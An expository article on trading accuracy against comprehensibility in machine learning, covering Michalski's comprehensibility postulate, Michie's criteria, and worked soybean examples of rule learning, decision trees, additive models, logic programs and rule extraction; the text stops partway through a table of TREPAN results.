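# Accuracy versus human-readable structure in machine-learned models

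## What did Michalski and Michie ask of a learned model?

Machine learning is the study of programs that get better at a task by working through data. In its most common form, learning from examples, a program receives cases with known answers and produces a model, which may be a rule, a formula or another program, that predicts the answer for a new case from its description. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, while others consist of millions of numbers that nobody can usefully read. In the 1980s two computer scientists, Ryszard Michalski at the University of Illinois and Donald Michie at the University of Edinburgh, wanted learned models to be in a form that people could understand and use, as well as to predict correctly. Researchers have argued ever since about what must be given up to meet that demand and whether anyone has met it.

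Soybean disease is a convenient example because Michalski's group worked on it. A record of past cases has one row per plant and one column per symptom or circumstance. The table below shows four imaginary plants, with columns and diseases taken from PLANT/ds, the diagnostic program that Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983) described in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

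| Month | Leaves | Mildew on leaves | Seeds | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | abnormal | upper surface | normal | powdery mildew |
| September | abnormal | upper surface | normal | powdery mildew |
| August | abnormal | lower surface | normal | downy mildew |
| October | normal | none | abnormal, purple | purple seed stain |

A learning program searches such a table for patterns that distinguish the diseases. Here it might find the rule "if mildew grows on the upper leaf surface, the disease is powdery mildew", and a rule for each of the other two diseases. This set of rules is the model. Its accuracy is the share of correct diagnoses on plants not used in learning. Testing uses other plants because a program that merely stored the four rows would get all four right but couldn't diagnose a fifth plant.

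Another program might turn every symptom into a number, combine the numbers through several thousand learned weights and print the name of a disease. It might well be right more often. But a pathologist who asked why would get a list of weights for an answer. Computer scientists call a model of that sort, too large or too entangled for a person to follow, a black box. (A short rule that its owner keeps secret is a black box too, for a duller reason.)

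### Specialists who could not state their rules

The demand for readable models came out of expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts DENDRAL as the first; a Stanford team developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to work out molecular structures from chemical measurements. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, included the ability to give reasons on demand in the definition of an expert system. He classed software that made good decisions without this ability as something else, such as automatic control.

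At first the rules came from interviews, in which a "knowledge engineer" tried to draw out the rules behind a specialist's decisions. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's builders, described this step in 1977 as the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence. Michie's laboratory then tested whether the difficulty stayed constant as skills grew more complex, and found that the more complex the skill, the smaller the share of it that specialists could put into words. After nearly ten years of knowledge engineering, Michie doubted that more than about ten expert systems were making money.

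Yet specialists do pass on their skills, mostly by teaching apprentices through well-chosen cases, and a program that learns from examples can take the apprentice's place. Meta-DENDRAL, an extension of the Stanford system, had already learned rules for interpreting mass spectra this way. In the procedure Michie recommended, the program displays the rules it has induced, and the specialist considers whether they make sense to her and whether she can check them in her head. If the rules fail either test, she edits them or supplies more examples, and the program tries again. The rules have to be readable for this procedure to work, because a black box would give the specialist nothing to check.

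### The soybean study

Michalski and Chilausky put the two routes side by side in a 1980 paper, which a journal reprinted in 1999. One set of soybean rules came from plant pathologists' own accounts of how they make a diagnosis. The other came from a program that had worked through a few hundred cases already diagnosed by pathologists. Both sets then faced 340 test cases, with the results that Michalski and colleagues later tabulated for PLANT/ds:

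| | Experts' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere among the diagnoses offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.9 | 2.64 |

An example helps show where the experts' rules did worse. Their rule for powdery mildew has three significant conditions (late in the season, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface), which carry 80 percent of the weight, and two confirmatory ones (dry weather, and a temperature at or above normal), which carry 20 percent. For a plant in August with abnormal leaves, mildew on top, and normal rainfall and temperature, all three significant conditions hold and one of the two confirmatory ones does, so the rule scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The rule for downy mildew scores 0.79 on the same plant, because six of its seven significant conditions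 hold. PLANT/ds lists powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative, since the scores are within 0.2 of each other.

With scores this close, a rule set can contain the right symptoms for every disease and still rank the diseases wrongly. The table is consistent with this, since the experts' rules nearly always listed the correct disease but ranked it first less than three times in four. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the 80–20 split the engineers assumed, not from the pathologists. The team also chose the scoring method and cut-off for each rule set by experiment, which makes this a comparison between two tuned systems. The right answers were themselves pathologists' diagnoses, so the study found that a program could reproduce the experts' judgements better than the experts' stated rules could, as one would expect if Feigenbaum's bottleneck is real.

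Michie gave different figures for the same story. With 19 diseases, 307 training cases and 376 test cases, the expert's rules scored 83 percent and the induced rules over 99, misclassifying a single plant. He credited a 1976 paper by Chilausky, Barry Jacobsen and Michalski, as did Bratko and Michie in *Some comments on rule induction*. The induced rules led by 16 points in Michie's account and 26 in the other. Michie added that Jacobsen, the pathologist behind the hand-made rules, improved them to 93 percent, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules for his own reference.

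*Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports that Marion Edwards, a later user of the data, could not reproduce the scores of the expert's rules on the public copy and concluded that it differed from the data in the original study. She also noticed that the two rule sets contradict each other on one disease, phyllosticta leaf spot. The expert's rule requires normal or heavier rainfall, while the induced rule requires normal or lighter. The two versions of the data also differed on this point. She could find the conflict by reading the rules because both sets consisted of plain conditions, whereas it would have been very hard to see among several thousand weights.

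### The comprehensibility postulate

Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, turned the practical need into a general requirement, the comprehensibility postulate. Its first condition is that the machine must induce a symbolic description, built from named attributes, their values and connectives such as "and" and "or". This excludes the list of weights and much of conventional statistics. Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, later explained that a statistical analysis can establish that two variables are correlated, or fit a curve to points, but a human analyst still has to describe the regularity qualitatively and supply the reasons for it.

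Besides being symbolic, the description must resemble, in content and structure, what a human expert would write after looking at the same cases. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) quotes Michalski's wish that induced descriptions "bear similarity to human knowledge representations". This part of the postulate rules out formulas that are logically correct but would seem odd to a person. Logicians can rewrite any condition as a list of alternatives, each a string of simple conditions joined by "and". Michalski and colleagues warned that pathologists' knowledge, when written this way, can become very long and lose its connection with how pathologists talk. For example, a pathologist would say that in September or October downy mildew should come with mouldy seeds, and that in other months the seeds are irrelevant. The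 team added an "implies" construct to its notation to express such statements.

The induced soybean rules had no such construct, and one of them shows how much an accurate rule can differ from an expert's. For purple seed stain, the program produced two alternatives. One has eight conditions, including normal plant height and minor severity. The other has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. This second alternative omits discoloration, even though the disease is named for the colour of the seeds. It presumably worked because few other diseases in the data damaged the seeds but left the leaves normal. Michalski and Kaufman distinguish descriptions of what the members of a class have in common from those that only tell the class apart from its rivals. The second kind is enough if accuracy is the only goal, but a textbook would mention the purple seeds first.

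Each component of the description must also be a single chunk, meaning a piece of information that a person holds in mind as one unit. "Leaf spots with yellow halos" is a chunk for anyone who has looked at a sick soybean leaf, but a weighted sum of eleven measurements is not, even if every measurement has a name. What counts as a chunk depends on the reader and on the vocabulary given to the program. The PLANT/ds team chose 41 descriptors that a grower could judge in the field without a microscope, and kept their values coarse wherever finer ones would not change a diagnosis. Bratko and Michie discuss a program that had to recognise points on a diagonal line. Without an attribute for "x equals y", it produced a rule that looked weak and arbitrary. With that attribute, one condition is enough. They remark that a rule cannot exceed the power of the language the program is given to write it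 in, and the same holds for rules made by hand.

The components must also translate directly into natural language. In *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering*, Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues (2006) give an example from cancer research, where their program learned to recognise metastatic cases of a childhood brain tumour from gene measurements. One of its two rules, put into English, is that the cancer is likely to be metastatic if the activity of one gene is below a threshold, the activity of a second is within a range and the activity of a third is below another threshold. This requirement rules out quantities that are used in the calculation but have no name outside it. Readers may still learn little from a rule that meets the requirement, as they would here if they had never heard of the three genes.

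Finally, the description must combine numbers and qualities in one statement. The tumour rule does this by putting numerical thresholds inside an if-then sentence. So does the PLANT/ds entry for bacterial pustule, which gives August a weight of 1, July and September 0.8, June 0.6 and every other month 0.2. A purely numerical summary fails the requirement. So does a logic that allows only true and false, which would treat a case from late August as no evidence for a disease of September.

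Michalski considered adherence to the postulate "crucial", but Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that researchers rarely addressed it except by preferring simple models. Michalski's own group did the same. Michalski and colleagues wrote in 2006 that accuracy and understandability deserved equal emphasis, and contrasted their "transparent box" with the black boxes of others. Their program AQ21 selects rules without input from a human reader. It first discards every candidate rule whose quality falls more than a set percentage below the best, then picks the simplest of the rest, counting 4 points of complexity for each "and" and 10 for each "or".

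### Michie's criteria and the human window

A chess experiment that Michie had prompted showed that a model can be symbolic and still be very hard for people to understand. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, had written ID3, a program that learns decision trees, which are branching series of questions about one attribute at a time. He applied it to an endgame with king and rook against king and knight, to recognise positions in which the knight's side is lost within three half-moves. Chess masters need up to half a minute for some of these positions and occasionally get them wrong. From 715 examples and 49 attributes, ID3 built a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as the best program Quinlan could write by hand in months of work, and ran five times faster.

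Michie reports that a chess master then looked at the tree and could make no sense of any part of it. Every node tested an attribute that people had defined, so the tree was symbolic in Michalski's sense and its components were small. But there were too many of them, in an order that didn't match how a player thinks. Michie's laboratory had the same problem with other chess material, as did industrial partners with fault-finding for circuit boards. He would accept opaque programs in some applications, but not in the control of nuclear power stations or in missile warning. As a remedy, he proposed splitting a large problem into a hierarchy of small ones. WILLARD, a thunderstorm forecaster built this way, had thirty modules with a single decision rule in each.

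In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. The black box with several thousand weights can meet this criterion. The strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbolic form. The induced soybean rules meet it, but so does the 177-node chess tree. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the program to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has only studied the training data.

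The last criterion is demanding because it requires a comparison with studying the data alone. A grower who reads the soybean rules and then diagnoses plants correctly might have done just as well after reading the old cases, in which case the rules taught nothing. Jacobsen's decision to adopt the machine's rules looks like a success by this standard, but the story includes no measurement of his diagnoses before and after he adopted them. Muggleton and colleagues, who ran experiments with human participants thirty years after Michie proposed the criterion, knew of no earlier attempt to test any system against it.

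Michie also thought that teachable models fall within a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) summarises as the class of programs whose balance of storage and computation suits human understanding. Chess endgames show how a program can miss this window in either direction. A computer can work backwards from every finished game and store the correct verdict for each of several million positions. Looking up a position in that table takes almost no computation, but no one can memorise the table. A short program can instead contain little beyond the rules and search through all possible continuations. A person could learn this program quickly but could never finish running it by hand. A player's working knowledge is between these extremes, combining a moderate stock of patterns with a few steps of calculation from each.

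Michie's window concerns the load on a person who has to remember the whole description and carry it out. Michalski's postulate mostly leaves this load open. Its requirements are about what the pieces of a description look like, and only the requirement that the description resemble an expert's account bears on how many pieces there may be. The chess tree is too much for a person to remember and carry out, even if each of its tests is perfectly clear.

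### How accuracy became the only yardstick

Michie, then, judged machine learning on both predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the machine produced. By the 1990s the standard definitions had dropped comprehensibility. Muggleton and colleagues, who name the textbook author Tom Mitchell as an example, say this happened because comprehensibility, unlike accuracy, was hard to measure. A researcher can measure accuracy in minutes by setting some cases aside, running the model on them and counting the errors, and anyone with the same data can repeat the test. Measuring comprehensibility would have required volunteers, a task for them and an agreed definition of success, which the field lacked. In 1994 the French computer scientist Yves Kodratoff was still appealing to colleagues to find an objective definition.

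Comprehensibility, the second axis, remained a stated goal. A widely used 1996 definition of data mining asks for patterns that are "ultimately understandable", but Fürnkranz and colleagues judge that this quality has received less attention than any other in the definition. They suspect that researchers took it for granted wherever a model consisted of rules or trees. When accuracy was the only score, a symbolic program's readable form did not count in its favour, and Muggleton and colleagues hold that this ultimately favoured statistical methods. Those methods did later succeed. King notes that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of learned weights, now predict well without the explicit theories that scientists traditionally prefer. His chief example is AlphaFold 2, whose database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

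Readability and comprehensibility are separate properties, as the chess tree had already shown, but people often treat them as one when they assume that rules and trees are understandable. A model is readable if someone can write out its whole content as rules, a tree, a short formula or a set of curves. This depends only on the model's form, so one can check it without consulting anybody. A model is comprehensible to the extent that people who have studied it can apply it correctly to new cases, which is roughly the definition that Muggleton and colleagues eventually made precise. Comprehensibility therefore depends on who is reading, and the same soybean rules may be comprehensible to a pathologist but useless to someone who knows nothing about crops.

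Michalski's demand therefore raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by being readable, which theory and held-out cases can answer without human readers. The second is whether a readable form leads people to understand the model, which only experiments with people can answer. A good result on accuracy doesn't settle the second question, since Quinlan's tree lost no accuracy and the chess master still could not follow it.

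## How are readable models learned?

A learning program needs a language for writing models and a way to search for a good model among those the language allows. The language limits how far the result can satisfy Michalski's postulate, since a program that can only add up numbers cannot produce an if-then rule. The search determines which model the program produces and how long that model is. A reader can follow three such searches by hand using only eight imaginary soybean plants.

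| Plant | Rainfall | Temperature | Leaves | Downy mildew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | cool | clear | yes |
| 2 | high | cool | spotted | yes |
| 3 | normal | cool | spotted | yes |
| 4 | high | warm | spotted | yes |
| 5 | low | cool | clear | no |
| 6 | normal | warm | clear | no |
| 7 | low | warm | spotted | no |
| 8 | high | warm | clear | no |

Researchers call data in this form tabular data. Here, "diseased" means that a plant has downy mildew, and "healthy" means that it doesn't.

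### Rules by the AQ method

Michalski first described his rule-learning algorithm, AQ, in 1969, and an early version produced the induced soybean rules. AQ builds a rule set one rule at a time. It picks one positive example, here a diseased plant, as a "seed". It then looks for rules that the seed satisfies and no healthy plant does.

Suppose the seed is plant 2, which had high rainfall, cool weather and spotted leaves. The program starts from a rule with no conditions, which covers every plant, and goes through the healthy plants one by one, adding conditions that exclude them. Plant 5 differs from plant 2 in its low rainfall and its clear leaves, so either "rainfall is not low" or "leaves are spotted" will exclude it. Plant 6 had normal rainfall and still satisfies "rainfall is not low", so that candidate needs another condition, such as "temperature is cool". The program deals with plants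 7 and 8 in the same way, and drops any candidate that is only a narrower version of another. Three candidates remain:

- rainfall is not low and temperature is cool (covers plants 1, 2 and 3)
- rainfall is not low and leaves are spotted (covers plants 2, 3 and 4)
- temperature is cool and leaves are spotted (covers plants 2 and 3)

AQ considers only conditions that the seed meets (Riddle, 1999), which keeps this search small. With dozens of attributes, the list of candidates would still grow quickly, so AQ keeps only a fixed number of the best ones after each step.

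All three candidates are correct on the table, so accuracy can't decide between them. *The AQ19 System for Machine Learning and Pattern Discovery* (Michalski and Kaufman, 2001) lists eleven other criteria, from which the user of AQ picks some and ranks them. A grower might first want the rule that covers the most diseased plants, and then the one whose attributes are easiest to measure. Two of the candidates tie on the first criterion, at three plants each. A weather station records temperature, but somebody has to walk into the field to inspect the leaves, so the program picks "rainfall is not low and temperature is cool".

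That rule matches plants 1, 2 and 3, so the program sets them aside and takes plant 4, the only diseased plant left, as its next seed. This time only one candidate remains, "rainfall is not low and leaves are spotted", which completes the rule set for downy mildew. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, by Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, calls each condition a selector. Selectors joined by "and" form a complex, and complexes joined by "or" form a cover if together they describe every positive example and no negative one. A second run, with the healthy plants as positive examples, gives two rules, "rainfall is low" and "temperature is warm and leaves are clear".

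Real data contain errors and odd cases, and a cover that accounts for all of them gets long. AQ15 therefore counts how many training cases each rule covers. Rules with high counts describe typical cases, while those with very low counts may describe rare exceptions or typing mistakes. The user can delete the low-count rules and let the program assign any plant that no longer matches a rule to the class it fits best. To score this partial match, the program gives each condition in a rule a value of 1 if the plant meets it, and otherwise the share of the attribute's possible values that the condition allows. It multiplies these values together, then multiplies the result by the share of training cases the rule covers.

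For example, suppose only "rainfall is not low and temperature is cool" remains for the diseased class and only "rainfall is low" for the healthy class. Plant 4, with high rainfall and warm weather, now matches neither rule. Its score for the disease is 1 × 1/2 × 3/8, or about 0.19, and its score for health is 1/3 × 2/8, or about 0.08, so the program still diagnoses it correctly. But plants 6 and 8 get the same scores and are healthy, so the program misdiagnoses them. On a table this small, the deletion does more harm than good. Michalski and colleagues got better results with records of lymphography, an X-ray examination, where keeping one rule per diagnosis cut the rule set from 37 conditions to 10 with no loss of accuracy. On data about the location of tumours, however, keeping one rule per diagnosis lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

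The shorter rule set is easier to read, but readers can no longer work out every diagnosis from the rules alone. Some diagnoses also depend on the matching formula, which is numerical and doesn't translate naturally into a sentence.

Without such deletions, rules easily satisfy most of Michalski's postulate. They are symbolic, translate directly into English, can combine numeric thresholds with qualitative conditions, and are each short enough to hold in mind. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a rule set describes the whole model, while the single rule that applies to a case explains that prediction on its own. This is true only if the rules are unordered. AQ19 can also produce an ordered list, in which the program tries each rule only after those above it have failed to match. Such a list is often shorter, but a reader needs the first four rules to understand the fifth.

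AQ does less well on the requirement that a description resemble an expert's. The AQ19 manual includes a standard test problem about imaginary robots, in which the program learned four rules for one class. One rule concerns jacket colour, and the other three state that the head and body are both round, both square or both octagonal. A person would say that the head and body have the same shape. AQ listed the cases separately because it had no way to express "same", just as the program in Bratko and Michie's diagonal-line example had no way to express "x equals y".

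### Decision trees, greedy and optimal

A tree learner begins with all the cases together and looks for the one question that best separates the classes. ID3, the program behind the 177-node chess tree, measured "best" by information gain. This depends on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of the plants in a group are diseased, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

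Entropy is 1 bit, its maximum, for a group that is half diseased, and 0 for a group that is all of one kind. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by group size.

The eight plants start at 1 bit, with four diseased and four healthy. The question "is rainfall low?" sends plants 5 and 7 one way, and both are healthy, so their entropy is 0. The other six plants include four diseased ones, which gives an entropy of 0.918. The weighted average is 2/8 × 0 + 6/8 × 0.918 = 0.689, and the gain is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311. The other questions do worse:

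| Question | Yes (diseased, healthy) | No (diseased, healthy) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is rainfall low? | 0, 2 | 4, 2 | 0.311 |
| Is rainfall high? | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.189 |
| Is it cool? | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.189 |
| Are the leaves spotted? | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.189 |

Rainfall therefore goes to the top of the tree, and every plant with low rainfall ends in a leaf marked "healthy". The program repeats the calculation on the remaining six plants. The questions about temperature and the plant's leaves now tie with a gain of 0.459. If the program picks temperature, it separates three cool plants, all diseased, from three warm ones. A last question about the plant's leaves then separates plant 4 from plants 6 and 8. The finished tree has three questions and four leaves and classifies all eight plants correctly. Some programs measure mixture with the Gini impurity instead, which is 1 minus the sum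 of the squared class shares, but they grow the tree in the same way. On this table the Gini impurity also puts rainfall first.

The question about the leaves is based on only three plants, and with so few a pattern can easily arise by chance. Pruning removes such questions after the tree has grown. The program replaces a question and everything below it with a single leaf, marked with the most common class, and keeps the change if the tree is expected to do no worse on new cases. A common way to check this is to test the tree on cases that were set aside. If the program removed the question about leaves here, all warm plants would count as healthy, and plant 4 would become an error. Michalski and colleagues observe that pruning a tree has the opposite effect to deleting rules from a cover. Each path through a tree is a series of conditions joined by "and", so pruning removes conditions and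 makes the description too general, while deleting a whole rule makes it too narrow. Either can improve accuracy on noisy data.

ID3 and most of its successors are greedy, meaning they choose the best question at each point and never reconsider it. They can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose plants caught the disease in cool weather if their leaves were spotted and in warm weather if their leaves were clear, and the table held equal numbers of all four combinations. Either question alone would leave both groups half diseased, for a gain of zero, even though the two questions together classify every plant. A greedy program might start with an irrelevant attribute instead and end up needing a much larger tree.

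Optimal sparse trees avoid this by treating the tree as a whole. The program looks for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ (lambda) is a penalty chosen by the user. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. For the eight plants, the best trees of each size compare as follows:

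| Leaves | Errors | Cost with λ = 0.05 | Cost with λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.275 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

At the lower penalty, the four-leaf tree is best. At the higher one, a tree with a single question is best, and the user accepts two errors in return for a model that fits in one sentence. The penalty makes the trade-off between size and fit explicit, whereas in greedy learning that trade-off depends on the details of the pruning method.

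The difficulty is the number of possible trees. With ten yes/no attributes and no question repeated along a path, there are 810 ways to fill a tree with two full levels of questions. For three levels there are about 3.3 million, and for four levels about 19 trillion. Numerical attributes increase the number further, because each possible threshold becomes a separate yes/no question. An exact program cannot try every tree, so it uses bounds to discard many at once. Once it has found the four-leaf tree with an objective value of 0.20, for instance, it can ignore every tree with five or more leaves, since their leaf penalty alone is at least 0.25. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested one such program, GOSDT, among sixteen readable methods. They describe its trees as smaller than greedy ones but report that methods that optimise directly for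 sparsity take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

Judged by the postulate, a tree's questions are good because each is symbolic and easy to put into words, but their arrangement is sometimes awkward. A question deep in the tree applies only to the cases that reach it, so the reader has to remember the whole path. The path can also contain unnecessary conditions. In the soybean tree, the path to plants 6 and 8 is "rainfall is not low, temperature is warm and leaves are clear". AQ's rule for the same two plants omits rainfall, which makes no difference when the weather is warm and the leaves are clear. Rainfall appears in the path only because it is the tree's first question. Optimal search makes a tree smaller, which should leave the reader less to remember, but the formula does not reward an order of questions that a pathologist would recognise.

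### Generalized additive models

Rules and trees divide the plants into groups. A generalized additive model, or GAM, instead gives each attribute its own contribution to a running total:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the attributes of a case, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a function of one attribute that can be drawn as a curve. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary linear model. For a yes/no prediction, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, +1 about 73 percent, and −1 about 27 percent.

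The eight plants are simple enough to fit by eye. With β₀ = 0, these contributions work:

| Attribute | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | low −2, normal +1, high +1 |
| Temperature | cool +1, warm −1 |
| Leaves | spotted +1, clear −1 |

Plant 1 (high rainfall, cool, clear leaves) scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and plant 6 (normal rainfall, warm, clear leaves) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. All four diseased plants score above zero, and all four healthy ones score below. If the table gave rainfall in millimetres, a curve would replace the three rainfall numbers.

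This model and the tree can give different predictions. A ninth plant with low rainfall, cool weather and spotted leaves would score −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, an even chance of disease, but the tree would classify it as healthy at the first question. No plant in the table has this combination, so the data don't show which model is right.

Addition also makes "what if" questions easy to answer. A change from cool to warm weather lowers the score by 2 for every plant, whatever its rainfall or leaves. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, regards the ability to answer such questions as the best test of whether a person can understand a model. But a purely additive model cannot express an effect that depends on another attribute. It would fail completely on the imaginary disease that strikes spotted plants in cool weather and clear ones in warm weather, just as greedy tree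 learning did. Adding terms for pairs of attributes, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), solves this problem, and each term can be drawn as a heat map with one attribute along each side. Forty attributes make 780 possible pairs, so a model meant for reading can include only a few of them.

An explainable boosting machine is a GAM, normally with some pairwise terms, whose curves are sums of many tiny decision trees. The program starts by giving every plant in the table a 0.5 probability of disease, which leaves an error of +0.5 for each diseased plant and −0.5 for each healthy one. It then fits a one-question tree to these errors using only rainfall. The plants with low rainfall have an average error of −0.5 and the others about +0.17. The program adds only a small fraction of this correction to the rainfall curve. If the fraction is one tenth, low rainfall now contributes −0.05 and higher rainfall +0.017. The program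 recalculates the errors and does the same for temperature. Cool plants have an average error of about +0.25 and warm ones −0.25, so the temperature curve rises by 0.025 for cool plants and falls by 0.025 for warm ones. After adjusting for the plants' leaves, the program returns to rainfall, and it repeats the cycle for hundreds or thousands of rounds, until its predictions on held-out cases stop improving.

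This step-by-step correction of errors is called gradient boosting, and it also produces some of the most accurate black boxes. In those models, each tree usually combines several attributes, and thousands of such trees can't be simplified into something a person could inspect. In an explainable boosting machine, each tree uses one attribute, so all the rainfall trees add up to a single rainfall curve that a person can read. The program also repeats the procedure on random resamples of the data and averages the curves. This technique, called bagging, evens out quirks that depend on a few cases. After fitting the single-attribute curves, the program searches for the pairs of attributes that would most reduce the remaining error and fits terms for them in the same way. Weld cites a comparison of fitting methods in which boosted and bagged shallow trees gave the most accurate models of this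 kind.

Weld reproduces part of a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its curve for age is low and flat for young patients, climbs steeply after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Weld suggests that the jumps reflect how hard doctors try to save patients of different ages. A doctor can see the shape of the curve at a glance and would learn much less from a list of thresholds.

Even so, a GAM only partly meets the postulate. It uses named attributes, and it combines numbers and qualities in one statement better than rules do. It can even resemble an expert's account, since the month weights that PLANT/ds used for bacterial pustule are a small curve of this type. But a curve is not a verbal chunk. The model contains only the graph, and a person looked at it and wrote "Risk climbs steeply after 67." The reader also has to add up all the contributions to get a prediction, and the pneumonia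 model has 56 of them. Weld also warns that the curves are useless to anyone who is unsure what the attributes mean, and that it is unclear whether the models stay intelligible with more than two classes.

### Logic programs and invented concepts

The methods so far need a table with one row per case, but some knowledge does not fit into such a table. Whether Jake is Bob's great-grandparent depends on a chain of other people, and no fixed set of columns about Jake and Bob would capture every such chain. Inductive logic programming (ILP) instead learns rules about relations. An ILP program takes background facts (Jake is the father of Alice, Alice is the mother of Ted) and looks for if-then rules that separate example pairs for which the target relation holds from pairs for which it doesn't.

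Muggleton and colleagues used family relations to study how people read such programs. If the only available words are "father" and "mother", the definition of a great-grandparent begins like this:

- X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is the father of U, U is the father of Z, and Z is the father of Y.
- X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is the father of U, U is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y.

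Each of the three links can be a father or a mother, so the full definition has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. With the concept of a parent it needs only three:

- X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is a parent of U, U is a parent of Z, and Z is a parent of Y.
- X is a parent of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y.

Predicate invention is the step in which the learner introduces "parent", which it was not given. A predicate is a named property or relation, and Muggleton and colleagues count one as invented if the learned program defines it and the background knowledge does not. They measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a relation name or variable. By this count, the eight rules contain 96 symbols and the three rules contain 24. An invented predicate shortens a program when the program uses it repeatedly, but it can lengthen a program that uses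 it only once. "Grandfather" takes two rules and 18 symbols without "parent" but 21 symbols with it, because the program also has to define "parent".

The learner cannot try every imaginable concept. This was a serious obstacle for decades, and well-known ILP systems such as FOIL and ALEPH do not invent predicates. Metagol, the system that Muggleton and colleagues used for one of their experiments, restricts the search with templates called meta-rules. One template might be "P holds between X and Y if Q holds between X and some Z, and R holds between Z and Y", and another "P holds between X and Y if Q does", where P, Q and R are blanks for relation names. To learn "grandparent", Metagol takes a known example, such as Jake and his grandson Ted, and tries to prove it by filling in the blanks. It may use existing names or new ones such as p1, with more new names allowed in each round of the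 search. If it fills in both Q and R in the first template with p1, then uses the second template twice to define p1 by "father" and by "mother", it has a three-rule program that covers the examples. It must then check that the program does not also cover pairs who are not grandparent and grandchild.

Rules of this kind can also refer to themselves. For example, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. These two rules, together with the two that define "parent", cover any number of generations, which no tree or GAM over a fixed list of columns can do.

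Of these methods, predicate invention comes closest to Michalski's idea of a chunk. A person who has grasped "parent" can treat it as one unit and forget the two rules behind it. In the robot example, an invented concept of "same shape" could have replaced a list of three cases. But the program names its new concept p1, and the postulate requires parts that translate directly into natural language, so someone has to notice that p1 means "parent". This is easy for a family tree but may be impossible when the concept is new to the field. In experiments by Muggleton and colleagues, invented concepts helped readers with some problems but not others.

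### Rule extraction

Another approach is to train a black box for accuracy and then fit a readable model to its behaviour. This is called rule extraction, although the readable model is often a tree. The readable model learns from the black box's answers instead of the true ones. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, explain that this makes the two models agree much more closely than if both had learned from the true answers.

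Fidelity is the share of new cases on which the readable model gives the same output as the black box. It is different from accuracy, since a perfect copy of an inaccurate model has a fidelity of 100 percent. Suppose a black box for a yes/no question is right on 90 percent of cases and a tree agrees with it on 95 percent. The tree's accuracy can then range from 85 percent, if the black box was right in every case where they disagree, to 95 percent, if it was wrong in all of them.

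Extraction has a great advantage over learning from data because the black box can label any number of invented cases. An ordinary tree learner runs short of cases near the bottom of the tree, as happened with the three warm plants. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that uses this advantage. At each point in the tree, TREPAN generates random cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point, drawing values according to their frequency in the training data. It uses the neural network to classify these cases and considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a question.

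TREPAN also chooses which branch of the tree to extend first. It scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network still disagree. A branch that receives 40 percent of cases and disagrees with the network on a tenth of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10 percent but disagrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. This order is meant to increase fidelity as fast as possible before the tree reaches its size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

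The questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" For the eight soybean plants, the single question "are at least two of these true: rainfall is not low, temperature is cool, leaves are spotted?" classifies every plant correctly and replaces the whole four-leaf tree. It would classify the ninth plant, about which the tree and the GAM disagreed, as diseased. Doctors use similar criteria when they diagnose a syndrome from any three of five symptoms, so the form arguably resembles expert knowledge. But when the list of conditions is long, one such question can be harder to understand than several simple ones.

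On four datasets, TREPAN's trees reached these levels of fidelity to their networks:

| Data | Fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree | Questions in a tree learned directly from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
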